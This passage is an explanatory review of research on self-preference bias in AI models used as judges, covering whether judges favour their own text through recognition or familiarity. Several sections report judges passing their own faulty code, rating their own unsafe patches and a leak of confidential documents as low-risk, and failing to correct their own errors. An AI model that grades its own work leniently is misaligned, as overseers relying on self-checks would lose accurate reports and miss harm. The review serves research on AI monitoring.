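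If recognition is the cause, judges must be able to tell their own text from other text, and those that do this better should show more self-preference. A judge that mistakes another model's text for its own should favour that text too. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should favour another model's text as much as its own when both are equally familiar, even if it cannot tell who wrote either.

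### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used news summaries to test whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 each summarised the same 2,000 articles, 1,000 from XSUM and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail, two datasets that include human-written summaries. The researchers then gave each model an article with two summaries, one of them its own. In one prompt they asked which summary was better, to measure self-preference, and in another they asked which summary the model had written, to measure self-recognition.

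GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The other two models were less accurate, and Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human-written ones. The task was harder when the models saw one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 then distinguished authors with useful accuracy, and it rarely identified itself as the author, even of its own summaries.

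Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both models were more than 90 percent accurate. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition, and training on one dataset had similar effects on the other.

Fine-tuning on any task might have changed the models' preferences. To control for this, Panickssery and colleagues trained the same models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They trained other versions to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All of these models showed the same relation between self-recognition and self-preference as the others, which the researchers take as evidence that the training procedure did not create it.

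The control does not rule out the possibility that a model answers both questions by picking the summary it rates higher. Any training that changes this choice would then move both scores together, and the models' scores would fall on one line even if recognition had no effect on preference.

The researchers say that the correlation does not prove cause. Proof would require tools for tracing how a model reaches its answer, which they believed did not yet exist. Control tasks can rule out only one shared cause at a time, and some candidates are hard to classify. For example, if a model recognises its summaries by their wordiness, then wordiness is part of how recognition works, even though it looks like a separate cause of both scores.

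The study found evidence against the reverse explanation, in which a model recognizes its own summaries because they are better. When judges compared summaries written before and after fine-tuning, their average preference for the newer ones was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would mean indifference. Fine-tuning had not made the models better writers, so better writing cannot explain the rise in recognition. But the study had no human ratings of quality, so it cannot show how much of the models' preference for their own summaries was unjustified by quality.

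The order of the summaries also had a large effect. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 chose a different summary in 25 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58 percent and Llama 2 in 89 percent. In these cases, the model chose the same position in the prompt both times. To correct for this, the researchers averaged each model's confidence over both orders. If a model gives its own summary a probability of 0.9 in first place and 0.2 in second place, the average is 0.55, which counts as a slight preference for its own summary even though the model chose whichever summary came first.

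Most of Llama 2's scores depend on small differences of this kind. Panickssery and colleagues also counted only the pairs on which a model gave the same answer in both orders. They still found signs of self-recognition, but this left only about one pair in nine for Llama 2.

### Familiar text from any author

The perplexity formula given earlier is the same as multiplying the probabilities of a text's $N$ tokens and raising the product to the power $-1/N$. Suppose a judge reads two versions of a four-token phrase. It gives the tokens of one version probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, so the perplexity is

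$$(0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5)^{-1/4} = 0.216^{-1/4} \approx 1.5.$$

The other version has less expected words as its second and fourth words, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05. The product falls to 0.0036 and the perplexity rises to about 4.1. Both versions may be equally good, but if the familiarity explanation is right, the judge will tend to favour the one with a perplexity of 1.5.

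Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested this idea in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request. The judges were eight models whose answers appear in the data. They first measured each judge's bias as the difference between how often it agreed with people who preferred its own answer and how often it agreed with people who preferred the other one.

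GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight. Its verdicts matched people's in 94.5 percent of cases (1,852 of 1,960) when people preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 42.5 percent (118 of 278) when they preferred the other answer. Some of this 52.0-point difference may arise because the few answers that beat GPT-4's may have won only narrowly, making those cases harder to judge.

To test the effect of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given answer. Four of the six judges in this analysis favored lower-perplexity answers more strongly than the human voters did.

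Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that did not. When the differences in perplexity were similar, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. The exceptions were two early open models, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b. They conclude that the bias comes from perplexity, and that judges favour their own answers because they are familiar.

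The researchers could not obtain GPT-4's perplexity values, so they did not test the familiarity explanation on the judge with the strongest bias. Wataoka and colleagues later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as judges and found that perplexity affected these models' verdicts more than it affected people's. But the data contained no answers by those models with human votes, so the researchers could not compare how the models judged their own text with how they judged other text.

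*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that familiarity matters even when judges cannot be recognizing their own text. The judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, and none rated its own output. Each family's answers still received more support from that family's judge than from the other judges, by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

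Answers from the judge's own family were also more familiar to it. Their average log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the coefficient for a shared family fell by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. They call the fall descriptive and do not claim that familiarity caused the preference. A habit such as opening with a direct answer could make a text more familiar to a judge and also lead the judge to prefer it.

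### Whether current models recognise their own text

The recognition explanation requires models to be able to recognize their own text, but some studies have not found this ability. *Know Thyself?*, by Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects ranging from fiction to technical explanation. Every model then read all the texts and answered whether it had written each one.

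A model that always answered no would have been right 90 percent of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1 percent on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones. A model can score below 90 percent and still have some ability to recognize its own texts. For example, a model that answered yes to half of its own texts and a tenth of the others would be 86 percent accurate. Caution also affects the answers. GPT-5 almost never identified a text as its own, and in one case it reasoned that it should not claim authorship without certainty.

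Bai and colleagues also asked the models to choose each text's author from a list of all ten models. Accuracy was between 10 and 11 percent, and random guessing would give 10 percent. On the long texts, the models chose a GPT or Claude model 97.7 percent of the time, although those models had written only 40 percent of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated these two families with advanced systems and good writing, so their choices seem to reflect reputation more than style.

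Earlier studies of self-recognition produced conflicting results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on whether models can detect their own internal states, reports that Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition. The models in that study instead picked the answer they judged best. Laine and colleagues found that some models performed clearly above chance.

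St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trace much of this disagreement to test design. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety-related questions and code. Accuracy tended to be higher when a model compared two texts than when it judged one alone. It was also higher when the texts appeared in a user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier replies. In the summary experiment, GPT-4 compared two texts side by side, which is the easier test, while the models in *Know Thyself?* read one text at a time.

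Perceived quality explains part of the apparent recognition. St. Amand and colleagues compared accuracy with Elo ratings, which measure a model's overall strength from people's votes. When a user's message contained two texts, a model's accuracy at identifying its own rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which it outranked the other author. Against much stronger models, accuracy fell below chance, as it would if models claimed whichever text seemed better. The share of texts a model claimed as its own also rose with the share it rated as better, which accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the variation, depending on the type of task.

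Some self-recognition remains after the difference in strength is removed. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would recognize its own text if the other author had the same Elo rating. In the easiest format, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance, and 17 of them had 95 percent intervals entirely above chance. In the hardest format, which presented a single text as the model's earlier reply, every estimate was within 5 points of chance.

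However, equal Elo ratings do not guarantee that the judge would rate the two texts equally. The ratings come from human voters, and a model may rate its own style higher than those voters do. It could then label a text as its own because it prefers that text, whereas the recognition explanation assumes that recognition causes the preference.

Research on models' internal processing also suggests that their own text is distinctive to them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, or how spread out those predictions are, while the models read answers to the same 20 prompts. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats is equivalent to choosing among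 about a third fewer equally likely tokens.

A model could use this signal to recognise its own text, but the signal is also a form of familiarity, so it doesn't show that the model represents the text as its own. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews more direct evidence from Ackerman and colleagues, who found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own text on several tasks, while the base version, which hadn't been trained for conversation, performed poorly. They also found a direction in the model's internal activity that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text. St. Amand and colleagues note that recognition in that study weakened when the researchers made the texts equally long.

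### Familiarity and recognition in the same judges

In 2026, Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine judges with public weights, which let them calculate perplexity. They used their overestimation ratio from the previous section, where 1 means no self-preference.

For each judge, they sorted the outputs of all twelve generators into four equal groups by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each group. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, then calculated separate ratios for the outputs it recognised as its own and those it did not. The table gives the ratios with 95 percent intervals.

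| Benchmark | Most familiar quarter of outputs | Own outputs that the judge recognised | Own outputs that the judge did not recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.48 (1.10 to 2.61) | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.06) | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.03) | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |

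If familiarity explained all self-preference, judges would pass their own failures as often as equally familiar failures by unrelated models, a ratio of 1. In the most familiar quarter, the ratio is compatible with 1 on IFEval, only just above 1 on HealthBench, and about 1.5 on LiveCodeBench. Familiarity as Pombal and colleagues measured it therefore does not explain the bias on code.

The match in familiarity is only approximate, though, because a quarter of all outputs covers a range of perplexities, and a judge's own outputs probably sit toward the familiar end. The other three quarters contain too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable estimate. In the third quarter on LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio is 17.63 with an interval from 0 to 44.17. The pooled figure may also depend heavily on one judge. GPT-oss-120B had an overall ratio of 5.97 on this benchmark, while the other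 eight ranged from 0.83 to 2.21.

The link between recognition and leniency is much clearer in the code results. Judges were more lenient toward their own failures when they recognised the program (a ratio of 1.88) and stricter when they did not (0.72). On HealthBench, the judges showed no self-preference even for answers they recognised. On IFEval, the two ratios are too close to tell apart.

Models' tendency to claim good text as their own could also explain the code result, which otherwise looks like strong support for the recognition explanation. If a judge mistakenly thinks its own faulty program works, it will pass the program and may also claim to have written it because the code seems good. A judge that sees the fault will fail the program and may deny having written it. The ratio would then be higher for recognised programs even if recognition did not affect the verdict.

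One check would be to look at other models' faulty programs that the judge wrongly identifies as its own. If the judge passes those as often as the faulty programs it correctly identifies as its own, then believed authorship or perceived quality explains the leniency, and actual authorship adds nothing. Pombal and colleagues split only the judges' own outputs by whether the judge identified them as its own.

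They also found that the ratio was higher for longer programs. On LiveCodeBench, across all twelve judges, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs and 5.32 for the longest. Long programs are harder to check, so a judge may rely on a general impression of the code. That impression could come from familiarity, recognition or the same misunderstanding that caused the fault.

### Which predictions survive

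Experiments on two models support the prediction that a model will favor text it mistakes for its own. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. It then ranked Qwen's AlpacaEval answers 1.14 positions higher on average than before. Qwen, trained to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, ranked that model's answers 0.33 positions higher.

Training the models to recognise their own text had similar effects. After the most effective version of the training, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 positions higher and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven versions.

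These experiments show that training in recognition can change preference, but not that untrained judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The training rewarded a model for picking text in a particular style, and the model may have kept picking that style when asked a different question, without inferring who wrote it. Even if a judge can recognise its own text when asked to, it may not consider authorship when asked only about quality.

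Only some judge models have been found to recognise their own text, and only in some formats. Models that are better at recognising their own text also tend to show more self-preference. Perceived quality could explain much of this correlation, since models tend both to prefer the text they judge better and to identify it as their own.

Familiarity has better support as a partial cause. As this explanation predicts, judges favour familiar text even when other models wrote it, and they can do so without knowing who the author is. A stronger prediction is that self-preference disappears when texts are equally familiar. It did for most of the older judges that Wataoka and colleagues tested, but not on code in the newer study by Pombal and colleagues. Awuni and colleagues also found that judges' preference for their own model family did not disappear entirely.

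Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7, with their sources hidden. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

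Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in the average scores, but only after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The estimated bonus for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. With all ten judges it was 0.181 points, but it was not significant when the analysis let the bonus differ from judge to judge.

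The familiarity explanation predicts this result, because every selection used the same sentences. The recognition explanation also predicts it if the judges could not identify their own selections, and a classifier's success does not show that they could. But the result makes it less likely that judges favour their own choices of content when the wording gives them no advantage. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) similarly describes self-preference in the wider research as a small effect that varies between models and comes largely from style.

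Style may also connect the two explanations. A model's habitual wording lowers the perplexity of its text and gives it a cue for recognising that text, so an experiment that changes the wording can reduce both familiarity and recognition. To separate them, an experiment must change whom the judge attributes the text to while keeping the text the same.

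## Ratings when the model is told or shown that the text is its own

A prompt can state that the judge wrote a text, with words such as "you wrote this", or imply it through the layout of the conversation. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of user and assistant turns, and the assistant turns normally contain the model's own earlier replies. If a developer puts code in an assistant turn and then asks for a rating, the layout implies that the judge wrote the code, even though the prompt never states this.

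Whether the model is told or shown that the text is its own, the text stays the same, so better wording or content can't explain a change in the rating. Two 2026 studies that took this approach seem to disagree. Khullar and colleagues found that the layout had large effects and stated authorship had very little, whereas Chae and colleagues found that a stated label was enough to change scores.

### Three positions for the same action

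Khullar and colleagues compared three prompt formats. In the baseline, the judge sees the action in a user message in a fresh context. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within one reply. In the previous-turn format, the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. For example, the baseline prompt might describe clicking a link in a phishing email as a proposal and ask how risky it is, while the previous-turn prompt asks the same question after the agent appears to have clicked. The difference between the two ratings measures self-attribution bias. They ran both on-policy and off-policy tests.

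Two of the four main settings used SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub. In the first, models wrote patches and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale, and the benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. To get enough faulty patches, the researchers chose problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve. In the second, they planted code comments that seemed to come from the maintainers and encouraged unsafe practices, such as insecure shell commands or dependencies. They kept only the patches that followed this advice. The judge then rated each patch's security risk or decided whether to approve it.

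In the other two settings, agents operated a computer through text commands. One setting had 200 prepared scenarios with fixed actions. Half concerned phishing or scam emails, and the rest included fake malware warnings and legitimate system notifications. In the second, the model processed emails at a simulated company under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

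The paper counts ten models but names eleven, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. All date from 2024 or 2025, and most are no longer at the frontier.

### How much the ratings moved

Khullar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the judge's correctness ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, where the judge saw the patches in a fresh context. It fell to 0.92 when the patches appeared as the judge's own in a previous turn, and to 0.89 when they appeared as its own in the same turn.

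The ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working patches, and no change to the pass mark can undo that. If the judge had added two points to every patch's rating, the order and the AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for the increase by raising the pass mark.

This result concerns quality, but the evidence on harm comes from the other settings, where no software test supplies the right answer. In one of them, judges were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the format presented it as their own. The ratio doesn't show how many unsafe patches they approved, since increases from 1 to 5 percent and from 15 to 75 percent are both fivefold.

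In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Random variation would produce both kinds about equally often, so it can't explain the imbalance.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), an earlier workshop version of the research, reports that the mean risk rating across 65 high-risk computer-use scenarios fell from 82 to 61 on a 100-point scale when the action appeared in a previous turn. The drop was 15.6 points in the same-turn format. For patches, the same-turn format lowered the AUROC more, but the previous-turn format raised approvals of unsafe code more, so neither format is consistently worse.

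The computer-use averages may overstate the bias because Khullar and colleagues excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one. The model probably recognized the danger most clearly in those cases.

Results on simpler tasks are less consistent. In the workshop version, models raised their ratings of their own open-ended factual answers in 34.1 percent of cases, lowered them in 15.9 percent and left the rest unchanged. For essays about ethical dilemmas, both versions report that models rated the same essay less harmful when the format presented it as their own. But both also rank ten models from most lenient to most self-critical, and seven have scores on the self-critical side, down to −2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B. This ranking is inconsistent with the reported finding unless its labels are reversed.

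### Why fixed examples hide the bias

On the coding tasks, the bias was much weaker when the judge rated another model's patches in the same formats, and for many pairs of models it disappeared. The off-policy AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, as high as in the fresh context. The format alone was therefore not enough to make the ratings unreliable; the patch also had to be the judge's own.

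This is why a test on fixed examples can make a self-checking model look more reliable than it is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer has a judge block every patch with a risk rating of 5 or more. In a test on 100 insecure patches from other sources, the judge blocks 95, a miss rate of 5 percent. In use, the judge rates patches it has just written, and its ratings fall by 2 points. If 20 of every 100 insecure patches would have scored 5 or 6 in a fresh context, those now pass, and the miss rate rises to 25 percent. The developer could test the right prompt format and still miss this problem.

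The paper is unclear about which judge produced the AUROC figures. The text presents Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge throughout, but the caption of the matching figure describes GPT-5 rating its own code on-policy and Claude Sonnet 4 rating the same code off-policy. If the caption is right, part of the gap between the off-policy and on-policy figures (0.99 and 0.89) may come from the change of judge. The fall from 0.99 in the fresh context isn't affected, because there the same judge rated the same patches.

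Better evidence comes from a grid in which each model judged patches by every model, including itself. The bias was generally largest when the judge and generator were the same. The main text describes a comparison between ratings in a fresh context and ratings in the previous-turn format, but according to an appendix, the judge was told that another model had written the text. If the appendix is right, the grid varied the stated author as well as the real one.

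The off-policy result also doesn't hold outside the coding tasks. None of the judges had generated the actions in the 200 computer-use scenarios, yet their risk ratings fell when the format presented the actions as theirs. One possible reason is that a click on a link looks the same whichever model makes it, so the judge can't tell from the action that another model took it. A patch has a recognisable style, so a judge may not treat another model's patch as its own even when it appears in the judge's turn.

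Khullar and colleagues likewise suggest that the judge recognises its own work in some way. This seems to conflict with St. Amand and colleagues' finding that models were close to chance at recognising a single text presented as their own earlier reply. Both could be true if the cues that affect a rating are too weak for the model to identify the author when asked. Neither study tested this.

In an online discussion of the research, one reader suggested repetition as a simpler explanation. The content might appear twice in the context, once when the model produces it and once when the model rates it, and repetition might make anything seem more acceptable. But another model's patch in the same format would appear just as often, and it got little or no benefit on the coding tasks. The sample prompt for the previous-turn format also contains the patch only once.

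The same reader wondered whether the steps leading up to the action had an effect, which is harder to rule out. A model's natural reply fits the request it answers, and a patch inserted from elsewhere may fit less well. Answering a related question, one of the researchers guessed that ratings in a fresh context depend little on who wrote the patch, and that the self-attributing format produces the difference. That guess agrees with the paper's results for GPT-5's code but doesn't separate the effect of apparent authorship from that of the preceding conversation.

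### Errors that models correct only in the user's message

A related experiment moved mistakes from one turn to another. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave language models a question together with a wrong answer, such as 3 for the sum of 1 and 1. In one version the wrong answer was part of the user's message, and the model wrote a reply. In the other it was the start of the model's own reply, and the model could continue from there. The error was identical in both. Tsui calculated what he calls the self-correction blind spot as

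$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after the error appears in the model's own turn}}{\text{accuracy after the same error appears in the user's message}}.$$

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's and in 28 of 100 when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65 percent. The average was 64.5 percent across 14 open models that answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. Reasoning models, which do write one, had a small or even negative blind spot.

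Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to training data, which contains few examples of people or models correcting their own mistakes. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent.

He also found a direct effect of the turn marker on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, he computed the average difference in internal activity between errors in its own turn and errors in the user's message. When he shifted the activity toward the user-message pattern while the model processed an error in its own turn, the model corrected more errors. Random shifts of the same size generally had little effect.

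This supports the idea that the position of a text changes how a model treats it, but it is weaker evidence about grading because nobody asked these models for a verdict. A model starting a new reply to a user has a natural opportunity to object, while a model in the middle of its own answer may just finish it. Tsui acknowledges that the speaker and the position in the conversation always change together in his design, and he limits his claims to conversational role rather than authorship.

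The effect is also smaller for a model's real mistakes than for planted errors. When Tsui moved models' own errors into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. He treats this as a minimum for the share of mistakes that a model could have caught. For the rest, the model may lack the knowledge to answer correctly, in which case changing the format won't help.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, studied how seeing its earlier answer affects a model's second answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then answered again after receiving advice from a fictional second model. Its first answer was either visible in the earlier turn or replaced by "xx". Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 percent of cases when the first answer was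 visible and in 32.5 percent when it was hidden. Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Copying doesn't explain this. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5 percent of cases, so its answer still depended on the question.

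Attachment to its own choice could explain this, but so could seeing the answer written down, whoever wrote it. Gemma almost never changed its answer when that answer was hidden but the second model recommended the same one.

### Labels on selections without style

Chae and colleagues tested the effect of stating authorship, using the sets of 20 prewritten story elements that models had selected in their blind experiment, where self-preference had disappeared after controls. For each of the ten judges, they made 40 pairs, each with one set selected by the judge and one by another model. The judge had given both sets in a pair nearly equal scores when authorship was hidden.

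The judge then scored each selection separately. The prompt labeled it either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. No prompt named a particular model, so a model's reputation couldn't affect the scores. The table shows the average scores on the seven-point scale.

| Who made the selection | Label: "your own" | Label: "another language model" |
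|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to stories under the "your own" label. The label raised scores by about 0.43 points on average, while who actually wrote the story made almost no difference. The effect was 0.57 points for how much the story elements depended on one another, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for whether the story was worth telling, and 0.29 for coherence.

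Chae and colleagues also compared these scores with the blind ones to see which label caused the difference. Six judges raised their scores for "your own" and lowered them for "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "your own", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels. GPT-5.5 scored selections labeled "your own" about the same as it had blind and only lowered its scores for "another language model", so a higher score for "your own" than for "another language model" is not always due to leniency toward the judge's own text.

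This breakdown is less certain than the overall gap. In the paper's printed prompts, the labelled version also includes a statement, absent from the blind version, that someone had picked the elements as most useful for writing a story. That statement could change the scores by itself.

The researchers repeated the test with research proposals. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness, so judges evidently don't add a fixed bonus to everything labeled as their own.

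### How large the disagreement is

Khullar and colleagues tested whether telling a judge who wrote an insecure patch changes its risk rating. They presented identical patches in a fresh context with three different prompts. One said the judge had written the patch, another named a different model as the author, and the third didn't mention an author. Each judge's average risk ratings under the three prompts were typically within 0.5 points of each other on the ten-point scale. Moving the patch into an assistant turn lowered the ratings by much more than that.

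Even half a point is a difference in ratings. The studies used scales of different lengths, so the table divides each result by the range of its scale.

| Study and rating | Effect of the stated author | Range of the scale | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story elements, average | 0.43 | 6 points | 7.2% |
| Chae and colleagues, story elements, coherence | 0.29 | 6 points | 4.8% |
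| Chae and colleagues, research proposals, overall | 0.20 | 9 points | 2.2% |
| Khullar and colleagues, security risk of patches | typically up to 0.5 | 10 points | up to 5% |

The ratings of patches could contain an effect as large as the one on research proposals, and Khullar and colleagues would still describe the averages as close together. Only the average effect on story elements, and the larger effects on originality and on how the elements depend on one another, are clearly too big for that description. The conflict is partly about what counts as a small effect. Chae and colleagues tested whether labels have any measurable influence, and they had thousands of ratings, enough to detect a shift of a few tenths of a point. Khullar and colleagues tested whether labels could explain the much larger drops they saw with the previous-turn format, and found that labels could not.

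Differences between the tasks may explain what remains. A patch that builds a database query from unchecked user input has a definite flaw, and a judge that sees the flaw has little need to consider who wrote the patch. A set of 20 story elements has no right score, so the label may sway the rating. The smaller effect on research proposals fits this pattern, since a reader can partly check a proposal against known facts. But the proposals also differed from the story elements in length, format and rating scale. Chae and colleagues leave open whether labels would matter on tasks with checkable answers.

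Telling a model which model it is can strongly affect its answers when a task is subjective. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to assign one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Through OpenAI's API, which doesn't tell the model what it is, GPT-4o showed no preference between GPT and Gemini. After a one-line instruction that it was ChatGPT, 94.3 percent of its answers favoured GPT, compared with 0.2 percent after an instruction that it was Gemini. Telling it that it was *not* ChatGPT didn't have the same effect as telling it that it was, so mentioning the name can't by itself explain the result.

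These percentages don't measure bias in grading, because the models were rating names rather than texts and had to make a choice for every word. A model with a slight but consistent preference could pick the same name almost every time, while its ratings on a ten-point scale would shift only slightly. Lehr and colleagues did find similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and proposals for AI technology that had some connection to the model's stated identity.

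Naming the model can also introduce a different bias, because judges may score text higher or lower depending on whose name is attached. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluated one another's blog posts under true and false labels. The score for Claude's posts fell from 60 percent under the true label to about 18 percent when they were labeled as Gemini's. If all the judges favor one model's name over another's, the favored model will seem to prefer its own text and the other will seem to do the opposite. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by using anonymous labels. This bias may also be one reason Ansari and colleagues found no stronger preference when they attached models' names to medical answers.

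The difference between the labels is a less likely explanation for the disagreement. Both studies compared a prompt that attributed the item to the judge against one that attributed it to another model, and both had the judge rate one item at a time. Other differences are harder to assess. Chae and colleagues used models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which Khullar and colleagues could not have tested. Newer models might respond more to authorship labels, or the older ones might have responded to them too if the task had been more subjective.

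One experiment could test these possibilities together by having the same judges rate both insecure patches and story selections, varying the label and the turn independently for each item. Khullar and colleagues varied both for patches but added labels only in the fresh context, while Chae and colleagues used only labels. Nobody yet knows whether the label "another model wrote this" would cancel the leniency that judges show toward a patch in their own earlier turn.

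## Evidence on harm verdicts about a model's own text

Most of the evidence so far concerns quality, such as whether a program works or a summary reads well. A safety check assesses whether a text could do harm, and a judge that favours its own prose may still be strict about its own dangerous advice. Testing for self-specific leniency in harm verdicts requires harmful text by the judge, comparable harmful text by other models, and reference labels from people or an independent judge. Khullar and colleagues found that judges gave lower risk ratings to actions presented as their own, but they compared each judge's ratings across prompt formats. That comparison doesn't show whether a model calls its own harmful text safer than an independent judge does, and each of the studies below answers only part of that question.

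### Medical answers with safety criteria

HealthBench offers the right comparison, because twelve judges each graded their own answers and those of unrelated models. It is less direct evidence about harm, because its criteria range from medical accuracy to tone, and only some describe a danger, such as failing to send a patient to hospital. Pombal and colleagues also had no clinicians' verdicts on these answers and used as their reference a majority vote of five models, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families.

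The table shows how often each judge wrongly passed a failure, meaning a required point the answer left out or a fault it contained. The last column recalculates the ratio using only unrelated models from the same third of the quality ranking as the judge.

| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Ratio against models of similar quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
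| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.0% | 34.5% | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.8% | 38.7% | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.4% | 44.0% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
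| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.2% | 12.5% | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.0% | 31.1% | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Six judges were more lenient toward their own answers, and the 95 percent interval for each excludes 1. Five were harsher toward their own answers, although the interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 just includes 1. These results don't support a general rule that models excuse their own medical mistakes.

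Some of the ratios reflect the quality of the answers. A weak model's mistakes may be easier to spot, which would make it look strict toward itself. When Pombal and colleagues compared Claude Haiku 4.5 only with models of similar quality, its ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13, so its apparent strictness disappeared. Qwen3 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95. The two Llama models stayed strict, while GPT-5 and Gemma 3 4B stayed lenient.

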